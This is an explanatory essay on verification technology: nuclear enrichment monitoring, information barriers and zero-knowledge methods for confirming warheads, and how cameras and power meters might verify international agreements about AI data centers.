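Iran accepted more monitoring than any of these operators when it signed the 2015 nuclear deal. According to SIPRI, the terms included online enrichment measurement and electronic seals. Iran also promised not to enrich uranium beyond 3.67 percent. In January 2016 the IAEA installed its online enrichment monitor (OLEM) for the first time, at the Fuel Enrichment Plant at Natanz, which had 5,060 centrifuges in 30 cascades (IAEA, 2016).

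The IAEA had to send samples from Natanz to laboratories in Austria, and results could take three weeks or longer. The On-Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM) could show a change in enrichment the same day. The IAEA put its components in sealed boxes connected by special tubing and covered with a paint that shows tampering. A computer in a sealed cabinet calculated the enrichment, stored the results and transmitted them encrypted. Inspectors could also check the results on site.

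The agency kept taking some samples. If OLEM was accurate to 2 percent of its reading, it could have measured uranium enriched to 3.67 percent as anywhere from about 3.60 to 3.74 percent, so the monitor alone could not have settled a dispute over a small excess. It was much better suited to detecting a jump to 5 or 20 percent.

Iran never really tested the monitor by cheating, since it exceeded the 3.67 percent limit openly in July 2019, after the United States left the deal in 2018. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the deal's extra monitoring terms, and the IAEA lost access to the data from OLEM and the electronic seals. Iran disconnected OLEM and began removing 27 cameras in June 2022, as the agency's board censured it over unexplained traces of uranium at other sites. The dispute was not about what the monitor could reveal. Inspectors kept visiting Natanz and taking samples until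 Israel and the United States bombed the plant in June 2025.

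## Warhead measurements that return only a yes or no

The enrichment monitor at Natanz could report a percentage because Iran had already accepted a published limit. By contrast, every state with nuclear weapons closely guards how much plutonium and highly enriched uranium each type of warhead contains and how the pieces fit together, as Kütt and Glaser point out in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (2019).

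Treaties have mostly avoided the problem of verifying warheads by counting missiles and bombers instead. If a treaty required states to dismantle warheads, inspectors would have to check that each one was real, because a state could otherwise take apart dummies and keep its weapons. According to *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026), no state has yet tried to prove to a treaty partner that it has dismantled a warhead.

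The gamma rays and neutrons a warhead emits are the best evidence that a closed container holds one. But this radiation also reveals details of the warhead, because it depends on the isotopes present, the amount of material, its shape and whatever surrounds it. At Votkinsk, inspectors could measure a motor's outline without measuring its interior, but nobody can easily prove that any part of a detailed gamma-ray spectrum is free of secrets.

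Leaked warhead details could help a rival model the host's weapons and help other states build their own. A leak could also put the host in breach of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids nuclear-weapon states to help others acquire the bomb. In *The Trilateral Initiative*, Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the initiative, notes that this logically limits what those states may show the agency. Warhead measurements therefore need an information barrier between the reading and the inspector.

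### Agreed thresholds

The Trilateral Initiative's negotiators first looked for an instrument that could measure an object freely without picking up anything secret. They found none, so they decided to check attributes, properties that an object either has or lacks. *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) lists three. The container had to hold plutonium, the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 had to be below 0.1, and the plutonium's mass had to exceed an agreed minimum. The second condition separates weapons plutonium from the plutonium in most spent reactor fuel.

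A container could meet all three conditions without holding a warhead. A ball of weapons plutonium or a can of scrap would also pass. The negotiators knew this and accepted it. According to Shea, they considered confirming that objects were warheads, but that would have required trusted reference warheads and raised far greater security concerns.

The mass threshold also leaves some room for cheating. Seager (2007), in *Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System (TRADS) and Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS)*, warns that one portable American device might need a threshold well below the true mass. If each container held 4 kilograms of plutonium and the threshold was 2, a state could remove nearly half the plutonium and every container would still pass.

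The negotiators also assumed that losing about 1 percent of the monitored stock could matter strategically. If 1 percent of a large stock were bad, inspectors would have to measure about 230 randomly chosen containers to have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one bad one, assuming every measurement was right.

### From the detector to the light

The initiative's instrument, AVNG, combined two kinds of detector. An operator would put the container in a shielded chamber and close the door, which worked a security switch. A germanium detector would record gamma rays to determine the ratio of the two plutonium isotopes. Neutron counters around the container would record how many neutrons arrived together. Plutonium-240 atoms split spontaneously and release neutrons in small bursts, so the number arriving together indicates how much plutonium-240 is present.

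The computer needed both results to find the mass. Suppose the neutrons indicate 200 grams of plutonium-240, and the gamma rays indicate a ratio of 0.06. The container then holds 200 ÷ 0.06, or about 3,300 grams, of plutonium-239, and about 3.5 kilograms of plutonium in all. With a threshold of 2 kilograms, the inspector would see three yeses but not the ratio or the mass.

The designers wanted the secret numbers to exist only briefly. The computers had no hard drives, the software was stored on read-only chips, and the readings stayed in memory that lost its contents without power. A separate circuit, called the security watchdog, cut the power if anyone opened the system during a secret measurement. The results passed through a one-way link to the display, and the operator's only controls were simple switches.

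The instrument also had an open mode, in which inspectors could measure unclassified material and see all the data. The measuring computers received no signal indicating which mode was in use, so malicious software could not simply work as intended in open mode and misbehave in the other. This defence is good but incomplete, because such software could still infer from the readings that a weapon was in the chamber.

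American laboratories built two prototypes, and both developed intermittent faults that appeared only in secure mode, when nobody could see the diagnostics. Langner and colleagues report that engineers spent a lot of time looking for the causes. They suggest giving the host a private display of error codes, with a barrier to assure the inspector that the host is not using the display to tamper.

Smith's *AVNG* reports that Russia's VNIIEF weapons laboratory built the final system with American money. The laboratory demonstrated it in 2009, seven years after the initiative ended. In 2002 the initiative's working group had reported that no technical problem prevented inspections. That was too optimistic, because it was still hard for an inspector to trust the equipment.

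### Matching a template

Instead of checking thresholds, inspectors can compare an object with a measurement of one they already trust, called a template. This method can distinguish one type of warhead from another. Kütt and Glaser estimate that it takes minutes rather than the hours needed for an attribute check, because a cheap detector with low energy resolution is good enough. But somebody has to store the template, which is itself secret.

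Sandia developed the Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS) around 2000 to measure warheads and return only a yes or no. *Trusted Radiation Identification System* (Seager, Mitchell and colleagues, 2001) describes two small computers in one welded steel case, separated by a steel plate. The "red" computer handles the secret radiation spectrum, and the "black" one runs a hand-held keypad and display. They communicate by flashes of light through pinholes in the plate, and while secret data are present they may exchange only numbered messages from a fixed list. If the red computer sends the number for "confirmed", the black one displays that word.

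The red computer sorts the gamma rays into 17 broad energy channels. For each channel, it subtracts the template value from the new reading, divides by the expected uncertainty and squares the result. The object passes if the average of these squares is below 4, which means a typical channel may differ from the template by up to about twice its uncertainty. If the uncertainties are right, a genuine object would fail by chance less than once in a million measurements.

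The uncertainties allow for differences between genuine warheads. According to Seager's 2007 slides, TRIS allows an extra 20 percent around 662 keV, where americium-241 emits gamma rays, because plutonium gains americium as it ages. It allows only 1 percent at the main uranium-235 energy. A cheater would therefore have the best chance with changes that show up in the channels with larger allowances.

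When the system makes a template, the red computer signs it with a digital key generated from two random numbers, one from the host and one from the inspector. Neither side knows the key, which disappears when the power goes off. The host can then keep the secret template in its own building. If the host swaps the template for another, the signature will not match.

### Trusting the box

In missile inspections, the inspectors brought their own neutron detectors and the host bought one to examine. Seager and colleagues expect the host to supply the equipment for warhead inspections, because protecting the warhead's secrets takes priority. The inspector would then have to trust a device that the other side supplied and that shows only a yes or a no. Researchers have since proposed verdict-only devices for AI data centers, where the same difficulty arises.

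Tolk warns that ordinary testing will not detect a hidden switch, a feature that lets a device work correctly in tests and give false results in real use. A host could trigger one by radio, for example, or by pressing buttons in a certain order.

The parties can make a hidden switch less likely before they build anything. Tolk recommends a simple and open design, and buying the parts and software tools anonymously so that an adversary does not know which chips to alter. Tolk also recommends buying enough at once to last for the whole treaty.

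They can then make several copies and choose at random which to use, as MacArthur and colleagues proposed. In Kowitt and colleagues' version, the inspector supplies n copies, the host destroys all but two to examine them, and the parties use the two that are left. They put the chance that a malicious device escapes at

2 ÷ [n × (n − 1)]

which is about 2.2 percent for ten copies. But this is the chance that the host happens to spare exactly two altered copies, so it applies to a cheat who needs to alter both. An inspector trying to smuggle out a secret might need only one. A single altered copy among ten would survive 20 percent of the time, and it would take 90 copies to reduce that to 2.2 percent.

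Tolk notes that once a device has measured a secret object, nobody may take it to an outside laboratory, since some trace of the secret might remain. After that, only the host's trusted staff may be alone with the device, and the inspector depends on seals and on-site tests.

TRIS is an example of how thorough such tests can be. An eddy-current scanner induces small electric currents in the steel case and measures how they flow. In about ten minutes it can identify the case from the random crystal pattern in its welds, and in Sandia's tests it revealed holes that someone had drilled and then plugged or welded shut. To check the software, the inspector chooses a number and types it in, and the device computes a hash of that number and its program. The hash must match the one a trusted copy computes from the same number. If the number were always the same, a device with altered software could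 store the right hash in advance.

The first version still had gaps. The unit that sorted the gamma rays was outside the sealed case, and one logic chip held data that the software check did not cover (Weber, Strother and colleagues, *Next Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (NG-TRIS)*). Sandia's third version puts the red and black sides in separate sealed cases and lays out the circuit boards so that inspectors can X-ray them (Hamel, Hammon and colleagues, 2024, *Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)*).

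Even a device that works as designed can leak information through its behaviour. Tolk gives the example of a device that counts until it has enough data, so a short measurement reveals a strong source. TRIS avoids this by always counting for a fixed time.

### Britain and Norway build one together

Britain and Norway began work on an information barrier and on managed access in 2007, according to the UK government (2012). Because only Britain has nuclear weapons, the two countries could test whether a nuclear-armed state and a non-nuclear state can design a barrier together without sharing secrets.

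Britain and Norway also rehearsed inspections. According to slides published by the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA, 2016), Norway first played a nuclear-armed state called Torland, and Britain played Luvania, which had no nuclear weapons. In December 2008 the Luvanian team visited to negotiate what it would be allowed to see, and in June 2009 it monitored the dismantling of a pretend warhead. In 2010 the countries swapped roles and focused more on how a site's safety and security rules affect inspections. Swapping made sense because a British official who had only played the host might not notice how little an inspector can confirm.

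The partners built one device that detected cobalt-60, a substitute for weapons material that raised no secrecy concerns, and another that measured the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240. Both were limited compared with AVNG, which also checked mass. But the partners could publish the circuit diagrams and software, which shows that a barrier's design need not contain any secrets, and that the device handles secret information only when someone puts a warhead in front of it.

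The British-Norwegian device used a fairly simple modern microcontroller. Earlier American systems were less simple than their designers suggested. According to Kütt and Glaser, one needed five computers, and its successor ran a version of Windows XP.

### Old chips

Kütt and Glaser propose building a warhead detector with a processor so old that nobody could have planned to sabotage it for this purpose. Their device runs on an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s, with a 6502 processor designed in the 1970s. The processor has 4,237 transistors, whereas modern ones have billions, and hobbyists have mapped and rebuilt its entire circuit. To sabotage the detector, a manufacturer in 1980 would have had to hide a flaw that could defeat a device not yet invented and that nobody has found since.

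The old computer is fast enough to compare a gamma-ray spectrum with a template in 12 broad energy channels. Its program is about 4,000 bytes, short enough for both sides to read line by line. Kütt and Glaser used cobalt-60 as the genuine item and added a weak caesium-137 source to make a false one. They measured each 150 times, for two to three minutes at a time at the expected count rate, and the two sets of scores were clearly separate.

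The age of the chip is useful only if the parties can prove it. Factories still make the 6502, so a cheat could produce a new chip with an extra circuit and an old label. Kütt and Glaser suggest comparing the chip with the known layout under high-resolution X-rays. Their prototype also includes a newer power module and a chip that converts the detector's signal to numbers. It stops counting at 262,144 gamma rays, which takes 131 seconds at 2,000 counts a second and 175 seconds at 1,500, so an inspector who timed the measurement could work out how strongly the warhead radiates. A field version would have to hide the timing.

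Kowitt and colleagues object that an old computer still runs stored software that someone has to check. In 2026 they demonstrated a barrier with no software, made of about 500 resistors, transistors and other parts large enough to X-ray or test individually.

The method sends pulses of neutrons through the object and times their arrival. Neutrons with less energy travel more slowly and arrive later, and uranium-235 strongly absorbs neutrons of certain energies. The circuit counts only the neutrons that arrive between 54 and 58 microseconds after the pulse, when uranium-235 absorbs them, and between 95 and 105 microseconds, when it does not. It blocks all other signals before they are recorded, and the complete signal exists in only 15 of the circuit's parts. Rows of lights show the counts.

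The inspector divides the first count by the second. The ratio was 0.372 ± 0.008 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 ± 0.016 for a fake made of depleted uranium, which has very little uranium-235. The gap is about six times its uncertainty. Kowitt and colleagues acknowledge that they compared two extremes. If the ratio changes roughly in proportion to the missing uranium-235, a fake that lacked a tenth of it would shift the ratio by only 0.011, about the same as the uncertainty in comparing two such measurements. Detecting that shift reliably would take about ten times as many counts. They also left out days when the neutron source was unstable, did not test plutonium, and have not yet tried fakes with the right material in the wrong shape.

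The two counts could still reveal something about a warhead, so the researchers put a uranium foil of undisclosed thickness in the beam, a method developed in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (Engel and Danagoulian, 2019). The inspector measures the reference warhead and the candidate through the same foil. Equal results mean that the warheads match, but the inspector cannot tell how much of the absorption comes from the foil. The inspector does learn an upper limit on the warhead's absorption, since it cannot exceed the total for the warhead and foil together.

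### A measurement that comes out blank

Glaser, Barak and Goldston argue in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that information barriers add complexity and make equipment harder to certify. They propose never recording the secret. The idea comes from cryptography, where a zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

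*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014) describes a yes-or-no test that uses a neutron image of the warhead. Neutrons pass through the warhead to a row of detectors, and fewer arrive where the material is thicker or denser. Before the inspection, the host secretly loads each detector with the number of counts the warhead should block, so the preloaded counts form a negative of the image.

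Suppose the two sides agree that every detector should end up with about 1,000 counts, the number it would get with nothing in the beam. The host has privately found that three detectors behind its warhead receive 300, 500 and 700 counts. The table shows the inspection results for a genuine warhead and for a fake that lacks some material in the middle.

| | Detector 1 | Detector 2 | Detector 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
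| Loaded secretly beforehand | 700 | 500 | 300 |
| Through a genuine warhead | 300 | 500 | 700 |
| Total the inspector sees | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Through the fake | 300 | 650 | 700 |
| Total the inspector sees | 1,000 | 1,150 | 1,000 |

The genuine warhead produces counts of about 1,000 throughout, which the inspector could have predicted without measuring it. The fake stands out because a count of 1,000 normally varies by about 32, and a count of 1,150 is 150 too high, nearly five times the normal variation.

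The random variation in the totals must not reveal anything either. If the host loaded exactly 700 counts into the first detector, only the 300 from the warhead would vary, by about 17. The total in the third detector would vary by about 26. An inspector who saw enough results could work out the picture from these differences. The host therefore loads the detectors with real neutrons, which also arrive at random, so that every total varies by about 32.

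A dishonest host could load the detectors with 700, 350 and 300 to suit the fake. To prevent this, the host must prepare a set of detectors for each object, including the reference warhead, and the inspector then randomly chooses which set goes behind which object. With one reference and one fake, the host has a 50 percent chance of getting the pairing it needs. The chance of getting it in all of five rounds is about 3 percent.

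In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) calculate a host's chance of cheating undetected when nine of ten objects are fakes. The host succeeds if the one set of detectors the host prepared honestly happens to go behind the reference, a one in ten chance, or if the test misses a mismatch. If the test misses mismatches 10 percent of the time, the host's total chance is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19 percent. A second independent round would cut this to about 4 percent.

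They also built the system, using seven glass tubes of gel filled with tiny droplets of an overheated liquid as detectors. A fast neutron can make a droplet boil into a bubble that stays visible, so the detectors need no electronics. A pattern of aluminium and steel cubes stood in for the warhead. The researchers repeated each measurement ten times, for about four minutes each, to reach a total of about 1,190 bubbles per tube.

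The matching object gave a flat result, and chance alone would produce differences at least as large about half the time. Swapping the pattern left to right, adding a steel cube or removing one produced differences far too large for chance. Replacing one steel cube with aluminium was harder to detect, since chance alone would produce a difference that large 1.3 percent of the time. An inspector who rejected objects only when that probability was below 1 percent would have passed this fake. Recording four times as many bubbles would probably have revealed the substitution, but the neutron exposure would have taken well over two hours. The researchers used only one neutron energy and one viewing angle, and no nuclear material.

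Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues reviewed the 2014 proposal for Sandia in *Zero Knowledge Protocol*. They liked the inspector's last-minute choice, which would work with other instruments too and would make it less important to check every device. Their main worry was that the protocol keeps the secret only when the objects match. A mismatch reveals part of the hidden negative, and if the neutron source failed to switch on, the detectors would show all of it. A warhead placed slightly off centre would leave bright and dark edges. Even errors too small to notice in one measurement could add up over many and reveal the design.

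This also means that a host cannot safely show the inspector that the system rejects fakes. Marleau and colleagues suggest pooling the counts from all the detectors so that the inspector cannot tell which detector recorded which counts, though they could not rule out that the remaining variation would leak information.

### The first genuine warhead

A match proves only that the objects are alike. Marleau and colleagues note that all the items might match because they are all empty containers. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) makes the same point about all template methods, whatever radiation they use.

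The usual suggestion is to take the reference warhead from a deployed missile. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) argues that a warhead picked at random during a surprise visit is probably real, because a state that relies on its missiles for deterrence will not arm them with dummies. The argument is strong for current weapons but does not help with types a state has already retired, which may be the first it agrees to dismantle. Inspectors could also require the reference to pass an attribute test, which would at least rule out an empty box.

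The inspectors also have to keep track of the reference after choosing it. With TRIS they can store a signed template, but the zero-knowledge protocol needs the reference warhead itself at every inspection, so someone must guard it for years.

*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes a scheme for warhead records. The host publishes a cryptographic commitment, a short code that fixes a record without revealing it, and can later prove that its warheads stay within a treaty's rules without disclosing operational details. This makes it harder to rewrite a warhead's history, but inspectors would still need a physical check that the object in a container is the one in the record. Kowitt and colleagues also mention recent work at the China Institute of Atomic Energy on a zero-knowledge protocol that uses deep learning. So far these methods exist as protocols and laboratory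 demonstrations, and no treaty uses them.

### After a "no"

When a missile canister failed the INF neutron test, the host opened it. A host cannot do this with a warhead, so a failed measurement leaves the two sides with very little they can discuss. The object may be a fake, the device may be faulty, or the warhead may be genuine but unusually old. The host can probably find out which, but cannot show the inspectors its evidence.

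Repeating the measurement helps with random errors. If a genuine warhead fails 1 percent of the time and the host gets three attempts, the warhead will fail all three only once in a million cases. But a fake that fails 90 percent of the time would pass at least once in 27 percent of cases. The faults in the Trilateral prototypes suggest that errors may recur, and repetition would not help if they do.

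Marleau and colleagues point out that a host might also fail on purpose, as a threat or to keep others unsure of what it has.

Some devices can at least distinguish an equipment fault from a rejected object. Sandia's portable attribute system has a third display, "failure", which appears when its own checks fail. With AVNG, the inspector could switch to open mode and measure an unclassified source to see whether the equipment still worked. If it did, the remaining doubt would be about the object. The inspector would then have to accept the host's explanation or report a possible violation based on a one-word result.

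## Cameras and power meters in AI data centers

No agreement known to be in force in December 2026 requires sensors in a rival's AI data centers, so no government has yet had to decide how to respond to a "no" result from one. The closest arrangements are between the United States and China. In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents and a dialogue on risks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported that the channel was not yet working in mid-November. Days later the two presidents agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* mentions no way of checking compliance.

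Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, expect the United States and China to take a long time to reach binding, verifiable agreements. They add that the White House Accord, a voluntary pledge that American AI companies signed in September, does not oblige anyone to report problems to regulators. After the September summit, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

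An agreement would probably start with hardware, which inspectors can see and count. AI chips are processors built to do many calculations in parallel. Data centers house them in servers, which sit in metal cabinets called racks, about two metres tall. Training is the long computation that builds a model by adjusting its internal numbers step by step. Inference means using a finished model, for instance to answer a customer's question.

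Inspectors might want to check how many AI chips a state has and where they are, whether anyone is carrying out a large training run, or whether a site runs only the models its host has declared. Cameras help count chips, and power meters mainly help detect training. Neither reveals much about which model is running.

### What the main studies expect

Chip counting is the monitoring method closest to ready. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose that states register their chips, let inspectors check a random sample, and accept cameras that would show chips leaving. They rate a registry as highly feasible within a year. They give the same rating, within two years, to joint monitoring of a data center's perimeter and doors, and cite START's continuous monitoring of missile plants as a precedent. They estimate that it would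 take two to four years to have chips prove their location by answering signals from distant servers. These estimates are rough and assume that governments badly want an agreement.

Scher and Thiergart are much less confident about power meters. They assume the host is a state willing to spend billions of dollars on cheating, and they want monitoring to make a banned training run take more than a hundred times as long. Such a host would accept 20 percent slower training to make its power use look like inference. They think power readings could work better if an inspector first reviewed the host's code, recorded the power that the approved work drew, and later checked that the readings still matched.

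*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that had not been peer reviewed, describes six largely independent layers of verification. Three rely on people, such as whistleblowers, and one on security features inside the chips. The other two use external devices: network taps, which copy the data passing between chips, and analog sensors, which measure physical quantities such as power. Baker and colleagues say that, for the sensors, someone still has to work out how much power a given computation should draw, design suitable meters and build tamper-proof enclosures. Until then, they expect a determined state to be able to get around the device-based layers.

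In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude that states cannot yet verify rules on data center computing but could after five years of serious effort. They deliberately assume difficult conditions. In their scenario, a host can train a large model across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors have to monitor small data centers too, and intelligence agencies and armies use the same chips for secret work.

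All these estimates are expert judgments. In 2026, researchers tested some of the assumptions about power, but the case for cameras still rests mostly on their long use in other kinds of monitoring.

### Limiting a camera

Scher and Thiergart want cameras inside the halls to confirm that nobody adds, removes or tampers with chips, and they expect inspectors to install their own cameras. A camera good enough for this could also record the faces of staff, the labels on equipment and the cabling, which shows how the host connects its chips. The limits suggested below are inferences from the arms control cases, and they have not been tested.

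The most reliable limit is a coarse lens or a coarse image sensor. If each pixel covers a 5-centimetre square, a rack 60 centimetres wide and 2 metres tall is 12 pixels by 40. A server with eight chips, about 36 centimetres tall, fills roughly 84 pixels, so a missing server would be obvious. A face would be about three pixels wide, and letters 5 millimetres high would be a tenth of a pixel tall. The host could check the limit by holding up a card with black and white bars, as the Open Skies parties did with targets on the ground.

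A camera with coarse pixels could still reveal something about network traffic, because the status lights on network equipment flicker with the traffic, and a light too small to show up as a separate object can still brighten the pixel it falls in. An exposure of several seconds would average out the flicker with very little loss to the inspector, since people take minutes to remove a server.

Fixed cameras, like those at the Votkinsk gate, could be set up to show only the fronts of the racks and the loading doors. Doors are harder to monitor at a data center than at a missile plant, though, because some AI chips come on cards that fit in a backpack. Inspectors watching a door would have to search bags or rely on the cameras at the racks.

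The device could also send out only a list of changes, such as "rack 14, 10:32", while its pictures stay on site under both sides' seals for a few months in case of a dispute. The host would then reveal almost nothing on a quiet day. But technicians have lawful reasons to open servers. If a hall has 10,000 chips in 1,250 servers, and technicians open each server once a year, the device would report three or four changes a day. The inspector would have to match each one with a maintenance record, and sometimes visit to check serial numbers, because a picture cannot show which chips are inside a closed server.

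If the inspector owns the camera and the host receives the same list of changes, neither side can easily alter the record later. This arrangement copies the signed prints at Votkinsk and the shared photographs of Open Skies.

With all these limits, a camera could still do its main job, because even a very poor picture would show whether a server is missing. As at Votkinsk, the inspector would therefore lose little from the limits. But the camera would not show what the chips are computing, because the racks look the same whatever the workload.

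### What a meter shows at different speeds

Baker and colleagues propose using power meters to help check a host's declarations of what its chips did. The inspector repeats some of the declared computations on a separate trusted cluster, then uses the meter readings to see whether the declared work accounts for the electricity used.

Suppose a hall of 10,000 chips draws 10 megawatts when fully busy, or 1 kilowatt per chip including supporting equipment. In a day it uses 240 megawatt-hours. If the declared work accounts for only 228 megawatt-hours, the other 12 could have powered 500 chips all day. A meter that consistently read 1 percent low would hide another 100 chips. A host could also blame the gap on inefficient software. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) note in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* that energy totals only weakly limit how much computing a dishonest host can hide.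 The limit gets much tighter when the inspector can repeat the declared work.

One total per hall every 15 minutes is plenty for this bookkeeping. It would reveal how busy the hall is and when it shuts down. It might also hint at the kind of work, since demand for inference tends to be higher when customers are awake, but a host could fill quiet hours with other jobs. None of the 2026 experiments tested a meter this slow.

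A faster meter may detect training directly. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together, then exchange results and wait for each other, and they repeat this about once a second. The hall's power rises and falls with each cycle. Suppose it draws 10 megawatts for 0.65 seconds and 7 megawatts for 0.35 seconds. A meter that averages over one second reads

0.65 × 10 + 0.35 × 7 = 8.95 megawatts

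every time, and the cycle disappears. A meter that averages over half a second reads 10 megawatts, then 7.9, then 10 again.

Kimpson and colleagues simulated this with a published model of data center power. They compared halls doing inference with halls where one training run used most of the power, and set their detector to falsely flag 1 percent of five-minute windows from the inference halls. With at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second, it detected training in about 90 percent or more of the windows from the training halls. With one reading a second it detected training in 33 percent, and with one every two seconds it did no better than chance. The result depends on how realistic the simulation is, because real measurements of whole facilities are proprietary. Kimpson and colleagues had also not checked their model of inference against measured data.

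| One reading every | Readings per day | What a meter on a whole hall could show | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 96 | Energy used, shutdowns, perhaps a daily rhythm | Arithmetic and inference |
| Second | 86,400 | Large jobs starting and stopping; training in about a third of windows | Inference for the jobs, simulation for training |
| Half second | 172,800 | Training in most windows, and the time each training step takes | Simulation |
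| Millisecond | 86.4 million | Perhaps the phases within a step and hints of the model's design | Experiments on single chips, none on a hall |

The evidence for the millisecond case comes from meters attached to one chip. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 and took 10 million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on models that were new to it. It was nearly as accurate using only one reading in 256, or about 39,000 a second. The most recognisable part of training was the step in which the chip updates the model's internal numbers. The probe doesn't register steady current, so it cannot measure the total energy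 used, a limit that a host might like.

It is unknown whether a hall meter could do the same at a thousand readings a second. The signals of thousands of chips would overlap, and the power equipment between the chips and the meter would smooth out some of the detail. The host still has reason to be cautious. *Energon* (2025) reports that each AI model tested on a data center chip had a distinctive power pattern. Gargiulo and Kulp also cite research in which attackers used physical signals from chips to recover AI models' designs and text that users had typed.

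### Limiting a power meter

The simulation suggests limiting the meter by averaging its readings over half a second. The rhythm that reveals training has a period of roughly one second, while most of the detail that might expose a model's design probably varies much faster. Averaging should keep the rhythm and remove most of the detail.

However, a half-second average would still let through a ripple of nine cycles a second at about 7 percent of its strength. A host might therefore want a sharper filter, built from physical components so that software cannot switch it off. Kimpson and colleagues calculate that the host would then have to accept about 3.4 readings a second instead of two for the meter to cover the full range of training rhythms. The host could test the filter in an afternoon by connecting the meter to a load that switches on and off nine times a second and checking that the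 readings stay flat. This test is modeled on the Open Skies calibration flights.

Even with a perfect filter, a rival that measured the length of training steps over months could follow changes in the host's methods, because that length depends on the size of the model, the chips and the connections between the chips. A flow meter at an enrichment plant would similarly reveal information about the centrifuges over time.

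Where a meter sits matters as much as its speed. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used readings from each chip's own sensors, taken about once a second, including power, memory use and how busy the chip is. They identified training with 98.2 percent accuracy, although this fell to between 43 and 87 percent for the most difficult disguised cases. Slow readings can therefore reveal a lot if they come from every chip, whereas a hall meter at that speed performed badly in the simulation. The host's own software collects the chip readings, so a dishonest host could forge them.

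A single power reading for the whole hall protects the host better than separate readings would, and the inspector may lose little useful information. In the simulation, the detector still found the training run when the run used only a fifth of the AI equipment's power, which would be about 2,000 chips in a hall of 10,000. Nobody has shown this in a real hall, where batteries that smooth the load for the electricity grid could also flatten the rhythm in the training run's power use. Kimpson and colleagues suggest adding a meter on the chips' side of the batteries or on the batteries themselves.

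The inspector would want to own and seal the meter, because a host that controlled the only meter could fake the readings. Gargiulo and Kulp think an external probe would probably require inspectors to be on site continuously. A single meter at the hall's power input would be easier to seal than separate meters on 10,000 chips.

### An alarm in place of a reading

The meter could keep its readings inside the box and report only when one crosses a threshold. This works best when the rule is simple. If an agreement required a hall to shut down, an alarm for power above an agreed level would be enough, and the meter could be very slow. Scher and Thiergart mention shutting chips down as an option for emergencies, but point out that this could interrupt valuable work that AI systems may be doing.

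An agreement that allowed inference but banned large training runs would need a more complicated alarm. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, built one that needs no examples of training. He recorded the current drawn by one chip during permitted work, including idling, and had software flag anything that looked different. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows of training, including training he had disguised in several ways. Run continuously, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a typical delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. This is a good result, but it comes from one chip running one small model, and only about half an hour of the permitted work was inference, with the rest idling.

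The recordings of permitted work serve the same purpose as a template in warhead verification and have the same weakness. If they left out a lawful activity, the alarm could sound almost constantly, as it did during 99.97 percent of idle time when Kimpson left out idling. That would at least alert the inspector to a problem. If the host trained a model while the inspector was making the recordings, the alarm could miss hidden training and stay quiet during lawful work. An inspector would therefore need to supervise the recordings and occasionally test the alarm with real training. An alarm based on recordings from a single day also flagged, on average, 29 percent of the same lawful work on other days.

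An alarm in Kimpson's tests meant only that the chip was doing something the host had not declared. It did not prove a violation, because hidden training and ordinary non-AI work got similar scores. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in an IAEA inspection, which starts an inquiry and may have an innocent explanation.

For hall meters, the number of inquiries depends heavily on how long the inspector waits before raising an alarm. A 1 percent false alarm rate on five-minute windows gives about three false alarms a day in each hall. Kimpson and colleagues tried a rule that gathers evidence over a full day, which raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days of lawful work. Across 100 halls, that would be about one a week. The strongest disguise they tried went undetected under this rule in 13 percent of runs, but in small tests it needed nearly twice as much computing to train an equally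 good model.

### Lawful computing and outdated annexes

Critics can object that even a perfect training detector would not tell lawful computing from unlawful, because an agreement might permit small training runs or ban running a dangerous model that already exists. A hall's power meter cannot identify the model, and Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that it detects a regular rhythm in power use, which some work other than training also produces. Some inference jobs process large batches in step, and a chip's own power controls can cause a slow oscillation. Scher and Thiergart expect more of the danger to come from running and refining existing models, so an agreement that limits only large training runs may become less useful.

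The objection is correct, so inspectors can't rely on cameras and meters alone. These sensors are more useful for checking a declaration. An inspector who knows what a hall is supposed to be doing can check whether its power use fits, but needs other evidence, such as network taps, to find out which model is running. Neither sensor helps find chips in a hall that the host never declared.

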